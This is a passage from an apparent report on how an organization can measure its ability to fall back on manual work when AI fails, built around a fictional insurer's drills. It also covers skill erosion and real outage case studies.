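Assessors usually learn on simple claims, which are also the easiest to give to AI. If the insurer stops hiring beginners because the AI settles those claims, it saves money immediately, and its coverage ratio stays at 1.0 as long as the existing 50 assessors remain and keep passing their tests. The shortage appears years later, when they retire.

*When Not to Automate* could miss this loss because it scores the risk to knowledge one role at a time. Its example of a senior role with five years of experience and a high degree of expert judgement scores about 0.56, below the 0.70 needed to preserve a role on those grounds. A role scores even lower if its tasks are easy to write down, as a beginner's often are. Yet the method also assumes that expert judgement develops through years of practice and that documents cannot fully capture it. The insurer should therefore check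 which senior posts the holders of each junior post later fill.

The energy industry already compares the number of people leaving with the number arriving. POWER's *Bridging the Gap* cites International Energy Agency figures showing that, in advanced economies, 2.4 energy workers are nearing retirement for every entrant under 25, or 1.4 in grid-related jobs. T&D World's *Addressing the Utility Workforce Crisis* says that when mid-level staff leave, newcomers lose the people who would have mentored them. Both articles are about an ageing workforce rather than AI, but an insurer that automated its beginners' work could end up with the same age profile.

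The insurer can report how many trainees are due to qualify in the next four quarters alongside how many qualified people it expects to lose. If it expects to lose 17 and has six in training, the board can see the shortage in advance, while there are still experienced assessors to train new ones. The insurer could then set aside a share of simple claims for beginners to settle without AI, and treat the slower work as part of maintaining the reserve.

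## Timing the change to manual operation in a drill

The fictional insurer may have enough qualified people but still take too long to get them working. To measure its time to manual operation in a drill, the insurer needs to define exactly when timing starts and stops.

### Starting and stopping the clock

The clock starts when the AI stops giving usable results, even if no one has noticed. If it started when a manager declared an emergency, a team that spent three hours restarting its computers before the declaration would get the same time as a team that reacted at once. In a drill, the start is the moment engineers block the AI, and in an outage, the software logs show when the first request failed.

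If the insurer shuts the AI down on purpose, the clock should start with the order to stop, because nobody should use the AI's results after that. The AI may keep running for longer. *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* (Leach, 2026) gives second-hand accounts from several heads of information security who tested an emergency stop. They found that some AI services did not stop at once and that staff had to isolate them in a series of steps. The accounts include no times, but the insurer can easily time its own shutdown.

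The table divides the interval into six stages, with times from a drill at the insurer.

| Stage | Ends when | Time since the AI stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A handler reports that the AI has stopped | 15 minutes |
| Deciding | The manager with authority orders manual operation | 1 hour |
| Calling people in | The first qualified handlers are at their desks | 2 hours |
| Restoring access and records | They can open the files and know which claims the AI left unfinished | 3.5 hours |
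| Producing the first output | The first claim is finished | 4 hours |
| Reaching the service floor | The first of two consecutive days at 600 claims begins | 72 hours |

Restoring access takes time even though the insurer's records system still works. Staff who normally approve proposals may not have permission to set a payment themselves, and the accounts of people who moved to other departments may have lapsed.

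The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission divides the time in a similar way for tasks that reactor staff must do by hand after a fire. In guidance from 2007, it asks plants to show that staff have enough time to diagnose the need for an action, travel to the right place, perform the action and confirm that the plant responded as expected. The estimate includes small jobs such as finding the right procedure and checking out a radio, and it runs until the plant has responded.

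The insurer should record the clock time of each event rather than the length of each stage, because stages overlap. Engineers can restore access while handlers are still travelling. The insurer also keeps calling in handlers after the first claim is finished, because one handler can finish a claim but 40 are needed to reach the required minimum.

Timing each step shows which delays to fix. If the decision took 45 minutes because only one manager could make it and she was on a train, training more assessors would not help. ONC recommends that hospitals have a way to communicate during a failure that does not depend on the computers that run their records. Similarly, an insurer that could look up its staff's telephone numbers only through an AI assistant would lose time reaching them if the assistant failed.

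The measured time ends at the start of the first day on which the team meets the floor, including its limits on errors and waiting times, provided the team meets it again the next day. The insurer requires the second day because a team can have one good day by luck or by using up the easy claims. It therefore doesn't know the result until the end of the second day.

### Why the first finished claim is a poor end point

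The first claim took 4 hours and the floor took 72, so stopping the clock at the first claim would make the reported time 18 times shorter. One quick assessor with a simple claim can produce that shorter time. A manager could improve it in the next drill by keeping an easy claim ready, without making customers any better off.

The later stages may also be the hardest. FERC (2017) asked eight organizations that help run the North American power grid how they would restore power after a blackout if they had also lost the computer systems they use to monitor and control equipment remotely. All eight said they could, but more slowly, and that the late steps and those needing the most coordination would be affected most. At first, someone at a substation can work a switch by hand and telephone the control room with the meter readings. Once the restored areas begin to join up, operators need an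 up-to-date picture of the whole network, which is hard to assemble from telephone calls.

The eight organizations gave their own judgement, not the results of timed tests, but claims work probably has the same difficulty. An assessor needs only the file and the policy to settle the first claim, but a team settling 600 in a day also needs people to sort the queue by urgency, share out the work, notice when two people have picked up the same claim and answer questions from colleagues who are out of practice.

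### Time limits for control rooms and chemical plants

The electricity industry already has a rule for timing a changeover. NERC's standard EOP-008-2, *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, requires grid operators to plan for a transition of at most two hours from losing a control centre to having its backup fully in place. They must test the plan every year by simulating a loss, document how long the transition took and run the backup for at least two continuous hours. Failing to document the transition time is a violation of the second-highest severity. Running the backup for less than half an hour is as serious a violation as not holding a test.

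Under the standard, timing ends when the backup is fully in place, not when the first operator sits down there, and the backup must keep working afterwards. The insurer's drill is timed on the same principle. The operator's plan must also name who can decide to switch and describe how staff will manage risks to the grid during the transition. The insurer needs a similar plan for its first three days, such as a rule that the first handlers to arrive take only urgent claims.

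But EOP-008-2 tests backup facilities rather than work without computers. The backup must have its own tools for monitoring the grid, data links and power supply, so operators do much the same job in another place. For the insurer, the closest equivalent is switching to a second AI provider. The two-hour limit for switching to the backup is therefore no guide to how quickly people can take over work from AI, and a two-hour test run is weak evidence of how long they could keep doing it.

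A 2026 proposal would require chemical plants to prove that people can run them for 72 hours without AI while keeping errors within agreed limits. In one example target, staff would have 30 minutes to show that a unit was stable under manual control. The ordinary control and emergency shutdown systems would stay on throughout.

The proposal illustrates this with a hypothetical drill on a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids. The staff expect to stabilize the column in 15 to 30 minutes but discover that it could take much longer. One junior operator has seen manual operation only in training slides. No plant has carried out this drill, so the delay is a prediction.

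The 30-minute target is useful mainly because it ends when the unit is stable, which an observer can check against the instruments. Thirty minutes would not suit claims handling. Neither would 72 hours, because the insurer's team would spend all of that time just reaching its floor.

### The insurer's five-day drill

Engineers moved the insurer's claims team without warning to a copy of the claims system in which no AI responded. Copies of each day's 1,000 new claims kept arriving there. Other staff settled the originals with the AI, so no customer had to wait because of the drill.

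| Day | Claims settled | Backlog at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 900 |
| 2 | 300 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 500 | 2,100 |
| 4 | 600 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 600 | 2,900 |

The team met the floor on the fourth and fifth days, so its time to manual operation was 72 hours. If it kept settling 600 claims a day, the backlog would grow by 400 a day and pass the limit of 4,000 after:

5 + (4,000 − 2,900)/400 = 7.75 days

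The insurer therefore passes its three-day scenario, which would leave 2,100 claims waiting, but fails its 30-day scenario, which would leave 12,900.

The three-day pass depends only on the backlog limit. The team reached the insurer's minimum acceptable level of service just as the AI was due to return, so service would have been below that level throughout a real three-day interruption. The insurer should therefore check how many of the 2,100 waiting claims were urgent.

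A faster start would not be enough in the 30-day scenario, because a team that only meets the floor would still reach the backlog limit after ten days. Given its actual start, the insurer's team would have to settle about 956 claims a day from the sixth day onward to stay within the limit for 30 days. That would take more people or a simpler way of settling claims. For a three-day loss, the insurer would gain most by getting its existing people working sooner.

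Endurance is how long manual operation can continue before backlog, fatigue or errors pass a stated limit. In this case, the backlog would reach its limit 7.75 days after the loss of AI, or 4.75 days after the team reaches the floor. The drill stopped after five days, so this figure assumes that people would keep working at the same speed. The insurer should record overtime and error rates every day, because either could end manual operation before the backlog does. Manual operation can also end when something it depends on runs out. FERC recommended that grid companies check whether backup power at important substations would last through a slower manual restoration. The insurer might have a similar problem with temporary passwords that expire after a week.

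Staff could also take longer to change to manual operation in a real interruption than in a drill. The NRC lists delays that a demonstration at a reactor may miss: the people needed are on the far side of the plant, a door is locked, a valve is stiff, or another crew works more slowly. In some cases, staff can only pretend to turn the valve because the reactor is running. An expert exercise for a rule that the agency planned but later dropped suggested that plants should have twice the demonstrated time available. The guidance describes the exercise as an illustration and does not require that margin.

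Fire response differs greatly from claims work, but doubling the time is a simple way to test how fragile the insurer's result is. Suppose each stage of the build-up took twice as long, so that the team settled 100 claims a day for two days, then 300 for two days, then 500 for two days. After three days the backlog would be 2,500, and the insurer would still pass. But the backlog would exceed 4,000 during the sixth day, before the team had reached its floor.

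### Running a drill without harming customers

The insurer should begin with a simulation like the one above. FERC describes a similar method for grid operators, who could practise on their usual training simulator without using its remote monitoring and control functions. Support staff would enter each manual step into the simulator to see whether it would have worked. At the insurer, observers can play the customers when handlers telephone, and enter the handlers' decisions into the copied system. Colleagues playing customers are likely to be more patient than real customers, so the measured times may be too short.

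Next, a team of four handlers works on real claims without AI while everyone else continues as usual. The team might settle 60 claims in a day. A second assessor checks every decision before the insurer pays or refuses. This stage includes real documents and telephone calls, but the handlers can get help from colleagues who would be just as busy as they are in a real interruption.

The whole team should do live work only after that. One day at the floor would leave 400 real claims unsettled, which the AI could help clear the next day. Before the live day, the engineers should make sure they can switch the AI back on quickly. The insurer should deal with the problems from the first day before trying a second.

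Each stage will turn up practical problems that the procedure's writers did not foresee. Grid companies that had practised restarting the grid without remote control systems found that they needed security escorts for staff sent to distant sites. Using their meter-reading forms in a drill also helped them improve the forms. Yet most of the eight organizations in FERC's study had not included the loss of remote control systems in their restoration exercises.

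Before a live drill, the insurer should write down when it will stop. It might use these rules:

- An urgent claim has waited longer than the service floor allows.
- The error rate among checked decisions has passed its limit.
- The backlog of real claims has reached 1,000, a quarter of the limit.
- A storm or another emergency has begun.

One person outside the claims team should watch for these conditions and have the authority to end the drill without asking anyone. The claims manager is a poor choice because she may want to continue in the hope of passing. If the drill ends early, the insurer records how far the team got and treats the elapsed time as a minimum for the time to manual operation.

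### Announced and unannounced drills

If everyone knows that the AI will stop at 8 a.m. on Tuesday, the drill doesn't measure how long people take to notice that it has stopped, decide what to do and call people in. At the insurer, those stages took the first two hours, which is half the time to the first claim but less than 3% of the time to the service floor. A chemical plant that met a 30-minute target in such a drill would miss it if those stages added two hours.

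For the insurer, the greater distortion comes from how people prepare once they are warned. Managers can cancel leave, restore lapsed accounts and ask the best assessors to come in. Staff can reread the procedure over the weekend. A team that had prepared might settle 500 claims on the first day instead of 100, and the result would be a poor guide to its performance on an ordinary morning.

Announced drills are still useful. They are safer for a first attempt because people can ask questions beforehand and the insurer can arrange extra help. They also show how fast the team can work under good conditions. If a team can't reach the floor even with a week's notice, the insurer doesn't need a surprise drill to know that the team isn't ready.

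NERC's standard allows the yearly test to be announced. For reactor fires, NRC guidance calls for a demonstration by at least one randomly selected crew, which prevents managers from choosing their best people even if the crew knows the date. The insurer could combine both approaches by announcing the month of a drill, fixing the rota in advance and letting someone outside the department pick the day.

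A surprise drill can cause problems if staff believe the failure is real. A worried handler might tell customers that the insurer can't pay claims, or a manager might call the AI provider and demand a repair. Observers should therefore tell staff that it is a drill as soon as the manager has ordered manual operation, since the first two times will have been recorded by then. Observers should also know whom to call if a real emergency begins.

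The insurer should record whether each drill was announced and compare its result only with those from drills of the same kind. If the first drill was unannounced and the second was announced, the warning alone may explain a drop from 72 hours to 48.

### When the AI was wrong before it stopped

The drill so far has been based on the AI working properly until it stopped. If the insurer switched the AI off because its results were wrong, the team would begin with records they could not trust. Risk and Resilience Hub notes that manual procedures usually assume the previous system's output was accurate. If the AI had been giving bad results for days, people would carry its errors into their own decisions. A handler might correctly calculate the payment for a claim that the AI had wrongly matched to an expired policy.

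Staff must first stop the errors from spreading, because the AI's decisions may already be waiting in the payment system or in a queue of letters to customers. ONC recommends that hospitals have a written procedure for stopping and restarting data exchange between systems in an orderly way, and the insurer needs one too. Holding every payment would be simple, but would delay payments to customers whose claims the AI had settled correctly.

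The team then has to find the last reliable records. Suppose the fault began on one of the past 30 days and has affected 5% of claims ever since. Assessors can recheck 90 claims from the middle day of the period. If the fault had begun by then, the sample has about a 99% chance of including at least one affected claim. If assessors find errors, the fault began on or before that day, and if they find none, it probably began later. Each check halves the remaining period, so five are enough to find the day it began. The five samples total 450 claims, which 40 handlers could recheck in about three-quarters of a day.

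This shortcut works only if the fault continued every day once it had begun, the assessors can recognize its effects, and the AI made almost no other errors. If the AI already made some mistakes before the fault, one bad decision wouldn't show that the fault had begun, and the team would need larger samples to see whether the error rate had risen. The team would also need a different search for a fault that came and went or affected only one kind of policy.

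Even one day of searching would change the result of the insurer's drill. If the whole team spent its first day searching and then built up its output as before, it would reach the floor after 96 hours instead of 72, and the backlog would pass 4,000 after 6.25 days instead of 7.75.

Correcting the old claims would take far longer. If the fault had begun ten days earlier, the insurer would have 10,000 doubtful decisions. A team that could recheck 600 a day would need nearly 17 days, and would settle no new claims in that time. The insurer has to decide in advance which old claims to recheck first. It might start with urgent claims that the AI refused, because those customers may still be waiting for help, and leave small payments until last.

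To rehearse this, engineers can plant errors in the copied claims, as they would for an unaided test, but start them from a date that only the observers know. The observers time how long the team takes to notice the fault, stop the AI, find the start date and reach the service floor. They also check whether any planted errors survive in the team's own decisions. Leach suggests an exercise that combines a silent fault with a problem at the provider and a decision to suspend the AI. That would be a demanding first drill, and the insurer would learn from the results more easily if it had already practised a simple loss.

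Leach also separates restoring a service from restoring trust in it, so a repaired AI may be running long before people can hand the work back. Risk and Resilience Hub recommends writing down beforehand how recent the AI's data must be and which checks the AI must pass before it returns. Under the proposal for chemical plants, the AI would return only as an adviser at first, while people continued to run the unit and compared its advice with their own decisions. The insurer's handlers could make the same comparison.

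## Checking drill results against real interruptions

The fictional insurer measured its time to manual operation at 72 hours in a drill, but a drill includes only the problems its planners thought of. Real interruptions also include problems that planners did not foresee. Few of the interruptions documented in detail involved the loss of AI alone, so the insurer has to work out which parts of each case apply to it.

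### An accounting firm that gave up its software

The closest case is a Finnish firm with nearly 1,000 employees, one unit of which keeps accounts for other companies. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened after the firm stopped using a program that handled fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machinery. These assets lose value over time, and a Finnish company may record the loss, called depreciation, differently in its accounts and its tax return. Accountants have to track the difference every year because it is hard to trace once it has built up.

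The program calculated depreciation for both purposes, filled in the tax forms and prepared answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. In 2015, managers wanted more uniform software and replaced it with a general accounting system that did none of this. The accountants went back to spreadsheets. The old program apparently followed fixed rules, so it was ordinary software rather than AI. But it had taken over work that calls for an accountant's knowledge, and the firm still had its records and other software after giving it up. The insurer would be in much the same position if it lost its AI.

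For two years, nobody allocated the depreciation differences to the clients' assets. The old program had always done this, and the accountants did not know the work included this step. One accountant recalled that the people choosing features for the new system had left out the allocation function because they considered it a "luxury feature". The accountants could hardly object, since they could not list everything the old program did.

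Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* that the tax agency and clients were the first to ask why balance sheets did not match, some months after the change. An accountant quoted in the earlier paper remembered the delay as a year. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The firm had to hire consultants from the old program's supplier, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports. The firm had kept producing balance sheets throughout, so a drill that counted only finished work would have given it a good result.

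One of the accountants had known how to do the work and lost part of the skill, while another had never done it before the firm had the program, so she had nothing to remember. The firm had assigned one employee to attend outside training and pass on what it covered, but that employee left soon after managers dropped the program.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill as two vicious circles. The program made a tedious job easy and hardly ever failed, so the accountants stopped paying attention to what it did. They rarely opened its built-in explanations, and one recalled tuning out during training because the program already dealt with the new rules. As they forgot how to do the work by hand, they had more reason to rely on the program. Managers saw good results and had no reason to enforce training. The researchers built this model from a single firm and then asked professional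 accountants whether it made sense to them, which checks whether it is useful but doesn't test whether it is right.

To recover, the accountants studied the tax rules and the old program's manual. They could still open old client records in the program offline, and they used those records and the program's spreadsheet forms to work out how it had calculated its figures. Managers ran workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The recovery also took time from other work. One accountant who had mainly done basic bookkeeping now spent most of her day on fixed assets.

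An organization that loses its AI may not be able to recover this way, because a provider can withdraw a language model completely, and nobody can work out its method from a few old cases as they might with a depreciation formula. The insurer should therefore keep its own copy of the AI's past decisions, with the policy clause that each one relied on.

The evidence is mostly what people remembered. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, and in the earlier paper they had found only three people who had used both systems. Nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after the change, or counted their errors. The two papers give different figures for how long the firm had used the program, over a decade in the first and seven years in the second. The case is good evidence that staff can forget a step exists, but the insurer can't use it to estimate how likely that is.

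The insurer can check its own drill for forgotten steps because other staff settled the same claims with the AI. Observers can compare everything each method produced for a sample of these claims, including letters, accounting entries and messages to other companies. Suppose the AI also notifies a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, of every very large claim. A handler who did not know about the notice would not send it, and a colleague who checked only the payment would mark the claim as correct.

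### Four cyberattacks

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also damaged the equipment for controlling substations remotely. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. They could do this because the switches still worked manually and the crews knew how to use them. Repairing the control systems took much longer, and more than two months later the distributors were still doing some of the switching by hand.

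Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, suffered a ransomware attack on 19 March 2019. Its smelters kept running with more manual work than usual. After a week, Hydro reported that most of the division that shapes aluminium into finished parts was producing 70% to 80% of its normal output, but that the division's unit making products for buildings had almost stopped. The insurer should expect similar differences between its functions, and a single average would hide any function that had stopped.

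Ireland's health service shut down all its computer systems after a ransomware attack on 14 May 2021. Hospitals switched to paper the same day and kept emergency care going, but cancelled many outpatient appointments, which fell by about 80% in some areas. Within a week, the attackers handed over a key to unlock the files, but the health service needed until late September to restore nearly all of its applications. An insurer may likewise have weeks of work left after its AI provider announces a repair.

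The Japanese drinks company Asahi lost its ordering and shipping systems to ransomware on 29 September 2025. It could still brew beer but had no normal way of knowing where to send it. Staff took orders by telephone, fax and paper, and the company restarted its six Japanese breweries after about three days, giving priority to its best-known beer. Asahi reported that October sales in its beer business were more than 90% of the previous year's, while soft drink sales were only about 60%. Electronic ordering began to return in early December. The insurer could set similar priorities by settling its most common types of claim first, as long as urgent claims of other types did not have to wait.

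### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, a fault at Microsoft cut off many organizations' email. International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) gives the duration as 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC that day to 16:10 UTC the next. Microsoft (2026) blamed a hidden defect in its servers, which stopped responding under heavy traffic. The fault also affected Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Chats and meetings in Microsoft Teams worked for most of the outage, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*. Most organizations therefore kept many of their ordinary tools, so this outage resembles the insurer's planned loss more closely than a cyberattack does.

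Arab News' *England's health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage* reported that England's National Health Service (NHS) fell back on "other IT systems or paper records". A union leader said staff who took emergency calls could not refer patients in the normal way and a "massive backlog" was building up, although life-threatening cases appeared to be unaffected. Hospitals also cancelled some operations. In Canada, the hospital group Unity Health Toronto declared an infrastructure emergency and asked patients with urgent questions about appointments to call. It said patient care was unaffected, according to AM800 CKLW's *Microsoft outage impacting hospitals, universities and Via Rail services*. These accounts come from the organizations and the union themselves, and none includes a count of the referrals or appointments staff managed by other means.

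The Microsoft outage barely affected some organizations. Deutschlandfunk's *Microsoft-Panne* (2026) reported that the state government of Brandenburg, in Germany, had minor problems that did not affect its work. The government may have had good fallback procedures or depended less on the part of Microsoft's service that failed. An organization that comes through an outage unharmed should find out which explanation applies before it treats the experience as a successful test.

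The outage also revealed dependencies that are easy to miss. Worcestershire County Council, in England, still had its telephones, online forms and other systems, but people could not log in to its social care portals because these sent login codes by email. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Admits Outage Fix 'Is Not Taking as Expected'* (2026) reports that the council asked people to phone in urgent referrals. OpenAI's and Anthropic's connections to Microsoft 365 also returned errors, so an assistant that was running normally might have been unable to read a user's email. A fault in ordinary software could similarly make the insurer's AI useless for claims.

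Microsoft's customers had little information when deciding how to respond. They received the first notice about 20 minutes after the outage began, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软公布 Outlook 全球宕机最终报告* (2026). Microsoft took three hours to establish that the problem was a shortage of working servers rather than a surge in traffic, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). When engineers brought servers back, the waiting traffic overwhelmed some of them again. Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on 14 November, nearly 36 hours after it started. A team that resumed normal work at the first sign of recovery might have had to switch to its fallback procedures a second time.

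Some safeguards also weakened during the outage. IT之家 reports that the tool for removing malicious emails after delivery ran late, and that some users could skip the usual check on links. A drill that removes only the claims AI would not expose these problems. The insurer should ask which fraud and security checks depend on the same provider, and who would do them during an interruption.

### How far the cases can be compared

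The table shows the figures that come closest to those from the insurer's drill. A dash means that the accounts give no figure.

| Interruption | First manual output | Volume reached | Length of manual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm, 2015 | – | – | Skills still recovering after about two years |
| Ukrainian electricity distributors, 2015 | – | All customers reconnected within about 6 hours | More than two months |
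| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Same day | 70–80% of normal in most of the worst-hit division after a week | Several weeks |
| Ireland's health service, 2021 | Same day | About 20% of normal outpatient appointments in some areas | Up to about four months |
| Asahi, 2025 | Breweries restarted after about 3 days | October sales over 90% of the previous year's for beer, about 60% for soft drinks | About two months |
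| NHS England in the Microsoft outage, 2026 | – | – | – (the outage lasted 23 hours 50 minutes) |

The volumes measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the organizations. A customer has to be reconnected to the grid only once, whereas a hospital has to see new patients every day. Asahi's figures are for sales, which depend on prices and demand as well as on how many orders staff can process by hand. The table also has no error rates, and the accounting firm's experience shows how misleading output figures can be without them.

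The last column mostly reflects how long engineers took to rebuild the computers. Manual work ended when the computers came back, so the column shows the minimum time people could have kept going. That minimum applies only to the volume of work they were handling. Irish hospitals worked on paper for months partly by seeing fewer patients. If the insurer cut its claims processing by as much, its backlog would pass its limit within days.

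A cyberattack can take away records, email and ordinary software, all of which the insurer would keep if it lost AI, so in that respect it is a harsher test. But it is also milder in one way, because Hydro's press operators and Ireland's doctors still knew how to do their jobs, and some of the insurer's handlers might not.

These two differences affect different stages of the change to manual operation, so they don't cancel out. The insurer can expect to restore access to its records sooner than the victims of these attacks did. But going from the first finished claim to 600 a day may take longer than their experience suggests, because that stage depends on how quickly people can make sound decisions. The accounting firm's case is better evidence for that stage, although it has no daily figures.

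The cases are also unlikely to be typical. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that firms may not want researchers to see that their staff have lost skills, because it would hurt the firm's reputation. They found their own case by chance, while interviewing accountants about automation in general. Norsk Hydro was unusually open about its attack, and a company that had coped badly might have said less. The bias can also go the other way, because a very public failure can lead to an independent review, as it did in Ireland, while an organization that copes well with a short outage may never write about it.

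### The missing measurement

The best check on the insurer's drill would be an organization that lost only its AI and timed its return to an agreed level of service. None of these cases provides that. The study by Pedersen and colleagues at three Norwegian clinics is partly comparable because it measured doctors' colonoscopy results again after their AI was removed. But the clinics had planned the change, and the study compared average results before and after it rather than timing a recovery.

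*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) examines what remains in an organization after it withdraws an AI system, including workflows built around the AI and a loss of human judgement. One example is an experimental tool for scoring job applicants that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 and abandoned after failing to remove its bias against women. Frimpong writes that the reasons for the withdrawal are public, but that no independently verified account shows how the tool affected recruiters' later work. He considers this lack of evidence a finding, because people report on biased AI in detail but hardly at all on what happens inside the organization afterwards.

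Frimpong's other example is much better documented. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system to pick out childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. Frimpong's evidence covers the harm to these families and the slow payment of compensation, but not how quickly officials could assess claims without the system. It does show that correcting a distrusted AI system's decisions can take years after the system is no longer used.

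### Correcting the insurer's drill

Customers' reactions to a real interruption can add to the work. During an IT outage in July 2024 that may have affected about 3,700 general practices in England, some ambulance services reported a surge in demand. Pharmacies expected a backlog of medicine deliveries to last through the weekend even if the systems came back, according to The Independent's *Streeting urges patients to ‘bear with’ GPs as outage sparks major disruption*.

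Suppose nobody called the insurer's handlers about a late payment during the drill, but in a real interruption such calls would take up 10% of their time. Each handler would settle 13.5 claims a day instead of 15, so 40 handlers would settle 540 and never reach the team's floor of 600. If the calls reduced output by 10% from the first day, the backlog would pass 4,000 after about 6.9 days instead of 7.75. To meet the floor, the insurer would need 45 handlers present, or other staff to answer the calls. It can test the effect of the calls in a drill by having observers phone in as worried customers.

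Staff may complete work by hand that another organization cannot use. In October 2026, a network failure forced more than 12 hospitals in the Mass General Brigham group, in Boston, to use paper forms from about noon until systems began to return that night. WHDH's *Mass General Brigham dealing with network outage* (2026) quotes a woman whose husband had to stay in hospital after surgery because staff could not complete the electronic documents for his move to a recovery centre. A drill inside the hospital might have counted his paperwork as finished. Similarly, the insurer's handlers could approve an urgent repair and then find that the builder accepts orders only through an automated system. Before the next drill, the insurer should ask its main repair firms and its bank what they would accept, then send each a test order or payment prepared by hand.

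The insurer can also learn from its own short outages by recording the same events it records in a drill. An outage of about three hours, like Anthropic's on 3 September 2026, would have ended before the insurer's team finished its first claim, which took four hours in the drill. The insurer could still measure how long staff took to notice the failure, decide what to do and call people in. Suppose staff noticed within 15 minutes, as they did in the drill, but the manager never ordered manual operation because the provider kept promising a repair. The drill's one-hour figure for that decision would then be too low.

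Microsoft's three-hour search for the cause suggests that the manager should not wait for the provider to explain the fault. The insurer could require her to order manual operation once the AI has been down for an hour, whatever the provider expects. The insurer could also keep the manual team working until the AI has run without interruption for a full day. This would waste some effort in many short outages, and the insurer could measure how much from its records.

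## Setting a baseline and following the measures over years

The fictional insurer's claims team took 72 hours to reach its service floor in its first drill. If next year's drill takes 60 hours, the team may be better prepared, or it may have had easier claims or more experienced people on the rota. To find out which, the insurer has to measure the same things in the same way for several years. It also needs a baseline, a record of how well people did the work before AI.

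### Measuring before AI arrives

Gan and Gan would measure people's expertise before an organization deploys an AI tool. At that stage, the insurer should record how many claims each handler settles in a day, how many decisions are wrong, how long urgent claims wait and how many people can handle each type of claim. It should also keep the written procedures and a sample of closed claims with their full files. It cannot yet count AI dependencies or time a switch to manual operation.

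An organization may need to measure its baseline well before it officially launches AI, because by the launch some staff may already be using chatbots, and managers may have stopped training people for work they expect AI to take over. The baseline should also include a busy season. Otherwise, slower work during the first busy period after the launch will look like a decline in skill.

### Reconstructing a missing baseline

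Many organizations will not think to set a baseline until it is too late. Evaluators of development projects often have the same problem. The World Bank's *Can we trust shoestring evaluations?* doubted that more than 10% of current projects had any baseline data collected at the start, although this was an impression, not a count. *Reconstructing Baseline Data for Impact Evaluation and Results Measurement* (Bamberger, 2010) covers ways to fill the gap. According to the contents list on BetterEvaluation, they include administrative records, other existing data, people's recollections and group interviews.

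An insurer's records are unusually good for setting a baseline. Its claims system shows how many claims it closed each day in the year before AI, and old rosters show how many handlers were at work. If 50 handlers closed 1,000 claims on an average day, the average was 20 per handler. The insurer must check whether they had other duties, because an unaided test measures a day spent only on claims. Retired procedures help because they list everything a handler had to do before closing a claim.

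Error rates are harder to recover, because complaints cover only the mistakes that customers noticed, and customers rarely report overpayments. The insurer could instead draw 300 old claims at random and have two experienced assessors recheck them against the policy wording of the time. If 12 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 4%, and the true rate would probably lie between 2% and 7%. Mixing in recent claims, without telling the assessors which are which, would stop them from judging the old claims more leniently.

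Memory is the weakest source for a baseline. The airline pilots who told a researcher they often flew by hand still scored below the required standard when he tested them. Former handlers can explain an odd figure in the records, but their recollections shouldn't replace it. The insurer should label a reconstructed baseline as such and give it as a range, perhaps 18 to 21 claims a day. A later result of 17 is weak evidence of a decline if it looks like a serious fall only when compared with 21.

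### What to keep the same

The list of functions should stay fixed apart from logged corrections and reclassifications, and the four lengths of AI loss and the service floors should stay fixed too. The insurer also needs a bank of comparable test cases. It could store 1,000 closed claims with agreed answers, sorted by difficulty, and use the same mix of easy and hard claims in each yearly test. Each claim needs a copy of the policy wording that applied to it, because a claim that was valid in 2024 might not be valid under the 2027 policy.

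People remember cases and talk about them, so the insurer should give each assessor claims that neither she nor her close colleagues have seen. The NRC similarly does not let a nuclear plant reuse practical tasks and scenarios with other applicants the next day, even if the applicants already examined sign a confidentiality agreement.

As assessors become too familiar with the old claims, the insurer has to add new ones, which may be harder. It can check whether they are by including some claims from earlier years in every test. If assessors still decide 84% of the old claims correctly but only 78% of the new ones, the new claims are probably harder. If their score on the old claims falls as well, the assessors have probably become worse.

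### Linking old and new figures

After some changes to the business, old figures can't be compared directly with new ones. Suppose a new rule requires an insurer's claims handlers to check every customer's identity, which slows each claim. The insurer can have 20 handlers work for a week under each set of rules, half starting with the old rules and half with the new. If they average 15 claims a day under the old rules and 12 under the new, the insurer can multiply its old claims-per-day figures by 12/15, or 0.8, to compare them with the new ones.

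Multiplying the older figures by 0.8 puts them on the new scale, so a baseline of 20 becomes 16. If handlers settle 11 claims a day the following year, their output has fallen by 31% since the baseline. Without the link, it would seem to have fallen by 45%. The board should see the original figures too, because the link assumes that the new rule slows everyone by the same proportion. Each further link adds more error. When the old and new work have little in common, the insurer should start a new series.

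The insurer can handle a change in the service floor more easily if it has kept the daily results of its drills. The claims team settled 500 claims on the third day of its first drill, so if the board lowered the floor from 600 to 500, that drill's time to manual operation would change from 72 hours to 48. The insurer should recalculate every old drill this way before comparing it with a new one.

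### Five successes out of five

Suppose the insurer's emergency repairs team has passed all five of its drills. That sounds like a success rate of 100%, but a team that usually passes can easily pass five times in a row. If its true success rate were p, the chance of five passes would be p⁵. The lowest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

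p⁵ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

The team might therefore fail almost half of its future drills. With ten passes out of ten, the lower limit would be 74%, and the team would need 29 passes without a failure to show a success rate of at least 90%. A single failure lowers the limit considerably. With five passes out of six, it would be 42%.

The calculation assumes that each drill is a separate trial under similar conditions. Five drills with the same people and the same scenario provide less evidence than five separate trials would, because whatever helped the team once probably helped it every time.

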